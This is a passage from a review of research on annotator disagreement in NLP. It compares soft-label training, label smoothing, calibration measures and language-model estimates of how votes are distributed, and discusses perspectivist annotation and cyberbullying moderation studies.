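If one number per model cannot tell disputed items from clear ones, training on the annotators' votes might. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this by training DeBERTa, a model similar to RoBERTa, on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and testing it on 467 others. One version learned from majority labels (hard labels) and another from the shares of all 100 votes (soft labels). The results are averages over five seeds:

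| Measure | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label ECE (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Brier score against vote shares (lower is better) | 0.118 | 0.079 |
| KL divergence from vote shares (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Entropy correlation (higher is better) | 0.487 | 0.643 |

Entropy correlation measures whether the model is more uncertain on items where people disagree more. Both versions had about the same accuracy. A researcher who chose between them by majority-label ECE would pick the one that is worse on every comparison with the annotators, so the problem shown with the oracle also occurs with these two real models.

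Kohli also tried five strengths of label smoothing. The best one reduced KL divergence to 0.175, a little over half the reduction that soft labels achieved, but none raised entropy correlation above 0.489. The strongest smoothing beat soft labels on the most disputed third of the items, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but did worse on the clearest third, with 0.265 against 0.121. Kohli concludes that Wang and colleagues' claim holds for matching distributions overall but not for finding the disputed items. The first part of that conclusion is generous, since soft labels also did clearly better on KL divergence.

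The soft-label model could have had an unfair advantage, because the same 100 annotators supplied the training and test votes. When Kohli trained on votes from 80 of them and tested on votes from the other 20, soft labels still did better, with an entropy correlation of 0.577 compared with 0.417 for the best smoothing.

How many votes each training item needs depends on the measure. Kohli repeated the training with smaller random samples of votes and calculated how much of the improvement from hard labels to 100-vote soft labels each sample achieved:

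| Votes per training item | Share of KL improvement | Share of entropy-correlation improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About 10 votes are enough for most of the gain in KL divergence, while entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. KL divergence depends mainly on the majority label's probability, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. Entropy also depends on how the remaining votes divide. These numbers are probably a little optimistic, because Kohli always used all 100 votes on the validation items to choose which version of each model to keep. They also apply only to training, since the test items always had 100 votes. Testing against fewer would bring back the sampling noise described above.

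### Large language models

A large language model can supply a distribution without any such training. Researchers can read its probabilities for the answer options, sample many answers and count them, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the last two methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking for percentages came closer to the annotators' judgements than sampling did in over 90 per cent of comparisons. Pavlovic and Poesio had found the opposite with the much older GPT-3.5. On a hate-speech data set about Brexit, asking directly gave a mean DistCE of 0.36, while sampling gave one as low as 0.12. However, their test used only 101 items per data set, and many of those items had few votes.

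Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps models match the spread of human judgements, using models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. With two labels, their distance measure is the same as mean DistCE. On items that strongly divided annotators, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did better than comparable models without that training in only 18 per cent of comparisons. But prompting the models without that training to reason step by step before answering improved their match in 70 per cent of comparisons, so the problem may be the training rather than the reasoning itself.

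A good score in the test on divided items would not show that a model can recognise disagreement. Ni and colleagues chose items on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes, so a program that always answered "50 per cent" would never be wrong by more than 0.17. The lowest average error of any language model on any of the five data sets was 0.156. The result does show that the reasoning models were too sure of one answer.

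Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied the same question by giving ChaosNLI items to seven open reasoning models and comparing each model's probabilities before and after it reasoned. Reasoning brought the distribution closer to the annotators' in 19 of 21 cases, sometimes even when accuracy fell. This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' result, because Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself rather than with a model trained differently.

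Chen and colleagues then gave one model's reasoning to a second model and had the second model answer. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning text accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy but only 9 per cent of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The choice of answering model accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in distance. The reasoning text largely determines which label ranks first, while the rest of the distribution depends on the answering model. Chen and colleagues turned raw scores into probabilities by dividing each score by the sum of the scores instead of using the usual softmax, so their distances are not comparable with those in other studies. They report that the softmax led to the same conclusion.

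Small models trained on human votes often do better than large ones without such training. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, with 40 sampled answers per comment. The models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data set. Entropy correlation was 0.20 to 0.24 for the language models and 0.47 for RoBERTa.

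With 28 possible emotions and only three to five annotators per comment, even a perfect model would have a sizeable divergence. But RoBERTa was compared with the same noisy votes, so noise alone cannot explain its lower divergence. Inoshita and colleagues also tried using some of the human labels to correct the language models afterwards. Temperature scaling reduced the divergence by at most about 4 per cent, and the best method, which adjusted each emotion separately, reduced it by up to 14 per cent. Even after correction, all four language models had a much higher divergence than RoBERTa.

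## What the probabilities should mean and whose judgements count

These comparisons all assume that a classifier's probabilities should match people's votes. Many users instead want the probabilities to show when the classifier is likely to be wrong. Baan, Fernández and colleagues followed their 2022 paper with one on this difference, *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024). They ask whether a uniform prediction means that all the answers are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction.

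Suppose a question-answering system gives each of three answers a probability of one third. If the question is ambiguous and people would divide evenly among the answers, the system should present all three or ask the user what they meant. If the question has one well-known answer that the system never learned, the system should decline to answer. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which response is right.

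### Model error and human variation

One reading treats the top probability as the chance that the model's answer is correct. The best argument for this reading comes from practical uses, such as the diagnostic system that refers doubtful cases to a doctor. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer rarely cares how 100 other people would label the same item. Testing this reading also takes only one reference label per item.

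However, ordinary training does little to support it. Most classifiers are trained by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the single parameter setting that makes the training labels most probable. This procedure doesn't record how far that setting might be from the right one. Baan and colleagues add that good calibration on a whole data set may not carry over to individual predictions. They also knew of no study on whether people find systems with better calibration scores more trustworthy.

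The other reading treats each probability as the share of people who would choose that label. Maximum likelihood suits this reading better, because it pulls the probabilities towards the shares of the vote if the training labels come from randomly chosen annotators. This reading is also arguably fairer, since it keeps minority interpretations visible. But most data sets record only one label per item, so any spread in the predictions may be a by-product of the model's design and training.

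Researchers often describe calibration ambiguously. Desai and Durrett, for example, wrote that an event with a predicted probability of 70 per cent should occur 70 per cent of the time. Baan and colleagues point out that the "event" could be the model getting the answer right or a person choosing a given label.

The two readings correspond roughly to the standard statistical distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to handle a language with little training text. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves, so improving the model does not remove it. Baan and colleagues link model error to epistemic uncertainty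 and human label variation to aleatoric uncertainty.

A common way to separate them is to consider many plausible settings of the model's parameters, θ, instead of one. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the formula:

H(y | x) = H(y | x, θ) + I(y; θ)

The left side is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over the settings. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The last term measures how much the predictions differ from one setting to another, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

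The average of two networks' predictions does not alone show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. For example, two networks might be trained on the same data from different starting points, then given a question with two possible answers. If both predict 50/50, the average is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each network instead assigns probability 1 to a different answer, the average is still 50/50, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

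Baan and colleagues conclude that both kinds of uncertainty matter, but that researchers should not expect one distribution to represent both. In their view, the predictive distribution should represent human variation, and developers should estimate error by other means. Developers could train a separate model to predict the classifier's mistakes, compare several networks as in the example, or measure how far a new input lies from the training data.

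Later work on language models supports separating the two. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when questions had several valid answers, correct responses received higher uncertainty scores, which made them harder to distinguish from wrong ones. When questions were underspecified, the model often settled on one interpretation and its uncertainty scores stayed low. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) improved error prediction on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions by adding a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that comparing models also helps, because they disagreed more on wrong answers than on correct ones, even among the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores.

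An error estimate still needs a definition of error, which is a problem for items like the loom. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a ground truth for this is hard to find. It would fit their position to estimate the model's DistCE, its distance from the annotators' distribution. A near-even prediction would then have a low estimated error on the loom and should have a high one on the marathon runner.

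In 2024, Fernández and her co-authors said it was equally important to check whether a model's confidence predicts its mistakes, although the title of their 2022 paper, "Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree", sounds like advice to stop checking. They still reject using the majority label to judge a distribution that ought to represent people's differing answers.

### When one label is the right target

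Even when people disagree, a developer may want a model that applies one view consistently. A social media company, for instance, needs its hate-speech classifier to follow company policy, whatever the annotators think. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call data collection for this purpose prescriptive. Annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, much as they would in a survey.

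They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa in the table measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
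| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking people to apply criteria made no difference when they had no detailed guidelines. The ChaosNLI instructions, which Baan and colleagues reproduce in their 2022 paper, describe each label in a few words and give examples, so they are closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines. Detailed guidelines could have stated that weaving does not count as sewing, and the loom item would then probably have had a clear majority label. Whether such an item has one right label therefore depends partly on what the data set is for.

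With prescriptive data, the majority label estimates what the guidelines require, and majority-label ECE is a reasonable test. The same is true when something other than opinion, such as a biopsy, can settle the question. In their 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues say that prescriptive data sets have no data uncertainty by definition, so developers can safely train models to minimise ECE. This is too strong for real data. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines always leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement, and annotators in their prescriptive group still disagreed in about 6 per cent of comparisons.

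More agreement does not always mean better labels. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes guidelines that told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital even though the sentence said she had come "here" to get away from the chaos there. This problem matters little to a company that wants its policy followed, but it is more serious for natural language inference, where the aim is to model what readers infer.

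### Individuals, groups and the pooled vote

Fernández and her co-authors extended their approach to systems that write text, where even one person may give different answers to the same prompt. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) used data sets with at least five human-written texts per input for translation, text simplification, storytelling and dialogue. They sampled ten outputs per input from a model for each task, measured how much these differed from one another in wording, grammar and meaning, and compared the results with the variation among the human texts. The model outputs varied less than the human texts in translation and simplification, and more in storytelling and dialogue. For example, ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, while all ten model outputs used the same phrase. In a 2024 seminar talk, Fernández nevertheless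 concluded that the models came fairly close to human variability overall. The models included GPT-2 and others of that period, so the results may not hold for current systems. Giulianelli and colleagues note that their study does not separate variation within one person from variation across a population.

That distinction also matters for labels, and it is central to perspectivism, the view that data sets and models should preserve annotators' differing judgements. In an early version of this view, Aroyo and Welty proposed recording how a whole crowd interprets a sentence and using disagreement as a sign that the sentence is vague or ambiguous, or that a worker is careless. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Under the weak form, researchers collect many judgements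 but may still reduce them to one label. Under the strong form, they keep them all through training or testing. Basile and colleagues argue that this gives a voice to people with minority views, but acknowledge that it costs more and makes evaluation harder.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts a single ground truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. For others, such as whether a comment is toxic, Plank wants researchers to publish each annotator's labels separately and, where responsible, background information about the annotators. Vote totals alone would not meet this request, nor would they let DistCE distinguish different kinds of disagreement.

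Suppose annotators split 50/50 on whether a comment is hateful. They may belong to two equal groups, one unanimous that it is hateful and the other unanimous that it is not, or to a single population in which everyone is torn and could choose either label. A model that predicts 50/50 has a DistCE of zero in both cases. But if there are two groups, its DistCE is 0.5 when measured against either group's own judgements.

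To tell whether a 50/50 split comes from two groups that disagree or from people who are each torn, a researcher needs votes on more than one comment and has to know which votes came from the same person. A person's first vote predicts their second if the two groups disagree in the same way about both comments, but not if everyone is torn and votes independently each time. Collecting more votes on the same comment does not help, because the totals stay at 50/50 in both cases.

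Baan and colleagues (2022) assume that all annotators draw their labels from the same distribution. In their limitations section, they concede that this is a simplification. They add that a single set of votes may contain subpopulations that the pooled distribution does not represent, and that one population's distribution is not universally correct.

Pooling also favours whichever group supplies more votes. Let a share w of the votes come from group A, where a fraction a choose "hateful", and the rest from group B, where a fraction b do. The pooled share is

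wa + (1 − w)b

A model that predicts the pooled share exactly is off by (1 − w)|a − b| for group A and by w|a − b| for group B. If group A supplies 80 per cent of the votes, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the pooled share is 0.76. The error is then 0.14 for group A and 0.56 for group B, although the model's DistCE against the pooled votes is zero. Preserving the votes keeps group B's view in the data, but how much it counts still depends on which annotators are recruited.

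Annotator groups can differ in expertise as well as demographics. Aroyo and Welty asked medical experts and crowdworkers which relation a sentence expressed between haemophilia and a joint disease. The sentence said only that a physician had been the first to identify "the relationship". Experts chose "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while crowdworkers read the sentence more literally and did not choose it. Which group a model should match depends on whether its users want medical facts or an account of what the text says.

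### Modelling individual annotators

The alternative to predicting a pooled distribution is to predict what each annotator would say. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* treats label variation as irreducible, but that is true only for a model that sees only the text. A model that also has a record of how an annotator uses the word "sewing" may be able to predict that person's vote on the loom. This may be why researchers use the terms inconsistently. Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, describe annotator disagreement as "irreducible epistemic uncertainty", which is a contradiction under the definitions above.

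Majority voting can also hide an individual's consistency. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that two similar sentences can get opposite majority labels even if each annotator is consistent. Its model learns each annotator's labels separately within a shared system. On seven subjective tasks, the model matched or outperformed the baselines, and its uncertainty tracked human disagreement better than traditional estimates did.

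Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, set up a competition that tested both approaches. One task was to predict the pooled distribution for each item, and the other was to predict each named annotator's vote. Some teams predicted the individual votes and added them up to get the distribution. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, did this by giving a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, and the resulting distributions were competitive. Individual votes can't be recovered from a predicted distribution, because a 60/40 split does not show which annotators make up the 60 per cent.

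However, predicting individual annotators' judgements requires a record of who cast each vote and many votes from each person, whereas a pooled model needs only vote counts. In one of the competition's data sets, the same four people labelled all 500 items. In another, 872 people supplied about 32,000 ratings, or roughly 37 each. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators' habits in labelling and explaining were hard to detect in a single item but stable across many. The method therefore has little basis for predicting the judgements of a new annotator, who has labelled few or no items.

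Grouping annotators reduces the amount of data needed from each person, but the groups have to be meaningful. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that for some items, individual differences explain more of the variation than recorded characteristics do, so a demographic group can represent its members poorly. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead grouped annotators by how they label, and got better results than with either majority labels or a separate model for each annotator. This approach needs fewer models than training one per annotator, but it still requires knowing who gave each label.

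A model trained on one annotator's votes could learn that person's habitual errors as well as their views. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what an annotator believes from how reliably the annotator expresses it. Asking annotators to label some items again later would help distinguish a settled view from a slip or an arbitrary choice.

### A test on cyberbullying and irony

In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied how much a pooled model can achieve. In their main data set, five annotators rated each Instagram comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers analysed 9,553 comments that at least three annotators considered cyberbullying and for which one severity level had the most votes. All five annotators chose the same level for only 392 of these comments (4.1 per cent). That figure would have been higher if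 the researchers had included the far larger number of comments that most annotators considered harmless. Still, the annotators were following a prescriptive rubric with examples, so written instructions do not guarantee agreement.

Bisharat and colleagues trained a model on majority labels and measured its Brier score against the vote shares. They estimated that even a perfect model would score 0.069 because of sampling noise. The table shows what share of the gap to that score each step closed.

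| Model | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling on majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| With an adjustment fitted to the votes | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on the votes, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

The adjustment fitted to the votes has 12 parameters and leaves the trained model unchanged, yet it achieved over 95 per cent of the improvement from combining it with retraining. Fitting it to one vote per comment worked as well as using all five. On two other data sets, about irony and abuse, it was no better than temperature scaling, but retraining added only a little there too.

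The adjusted model was much less overconfident, but it still could not pick out the disputed comments. The correlation between its confidence and the annotators' disagreement was close to zero before the adjustment and weak afterwards. Kohli found a much clearer benefit from training on votes, but had 100 votes per item. Differences in the amount of disagreement are harder to detect with five votes per comment and disagreement on nearly every comment.

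Confidence was still useful for choosing which comments to send to a human moderator. When the model deferred the 30 per cent of comments about which it was least confident, it matched the majority label on 77.0 per cent of the rest. Adding perfect knowledge of the annotators' disagreement raised this only to 77.2 per cent. Bisharat and colleagues therefore recommend using confidence to select comments for review and showing moderators the predicted distribution. This takes both confidence and expected disagreement from one distribution, which Baan and colleagues advise against. It may be good enough for ranking comments, but a moderator cannot tell from low confidence whether people disagree about a comment or the model lacks the knowledge to classify it.

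The Instagram data do not identify the annotators, so Bisharat and colleagues used the irony data set, which records gender, to compare how well a model matches the judgements of different groups. Men and women called texts ironic at similar rates, 32 and 30 per cent, but the majority judgement among men differed from that among women on 26 per cent of items. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each gender supplied only some of the votes on an item.

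| Model | Brier score, men's votes | Brier score, women's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| With an adjustment fitted to the votes | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained to preserve the vote shares | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both groups gained, but the gap between them was 0.037 with the adjusted model and 0.038 with the model that preserved the vote shares. Bisharat and colleagues explain that a shared model gives one distribution per item, so it cannot give men's and women's judgements different weight. They also acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect sampling noise, which is greater for a group with fewer or more scattered votes. Separating the two explanations would require estimating the best possible score for each group.
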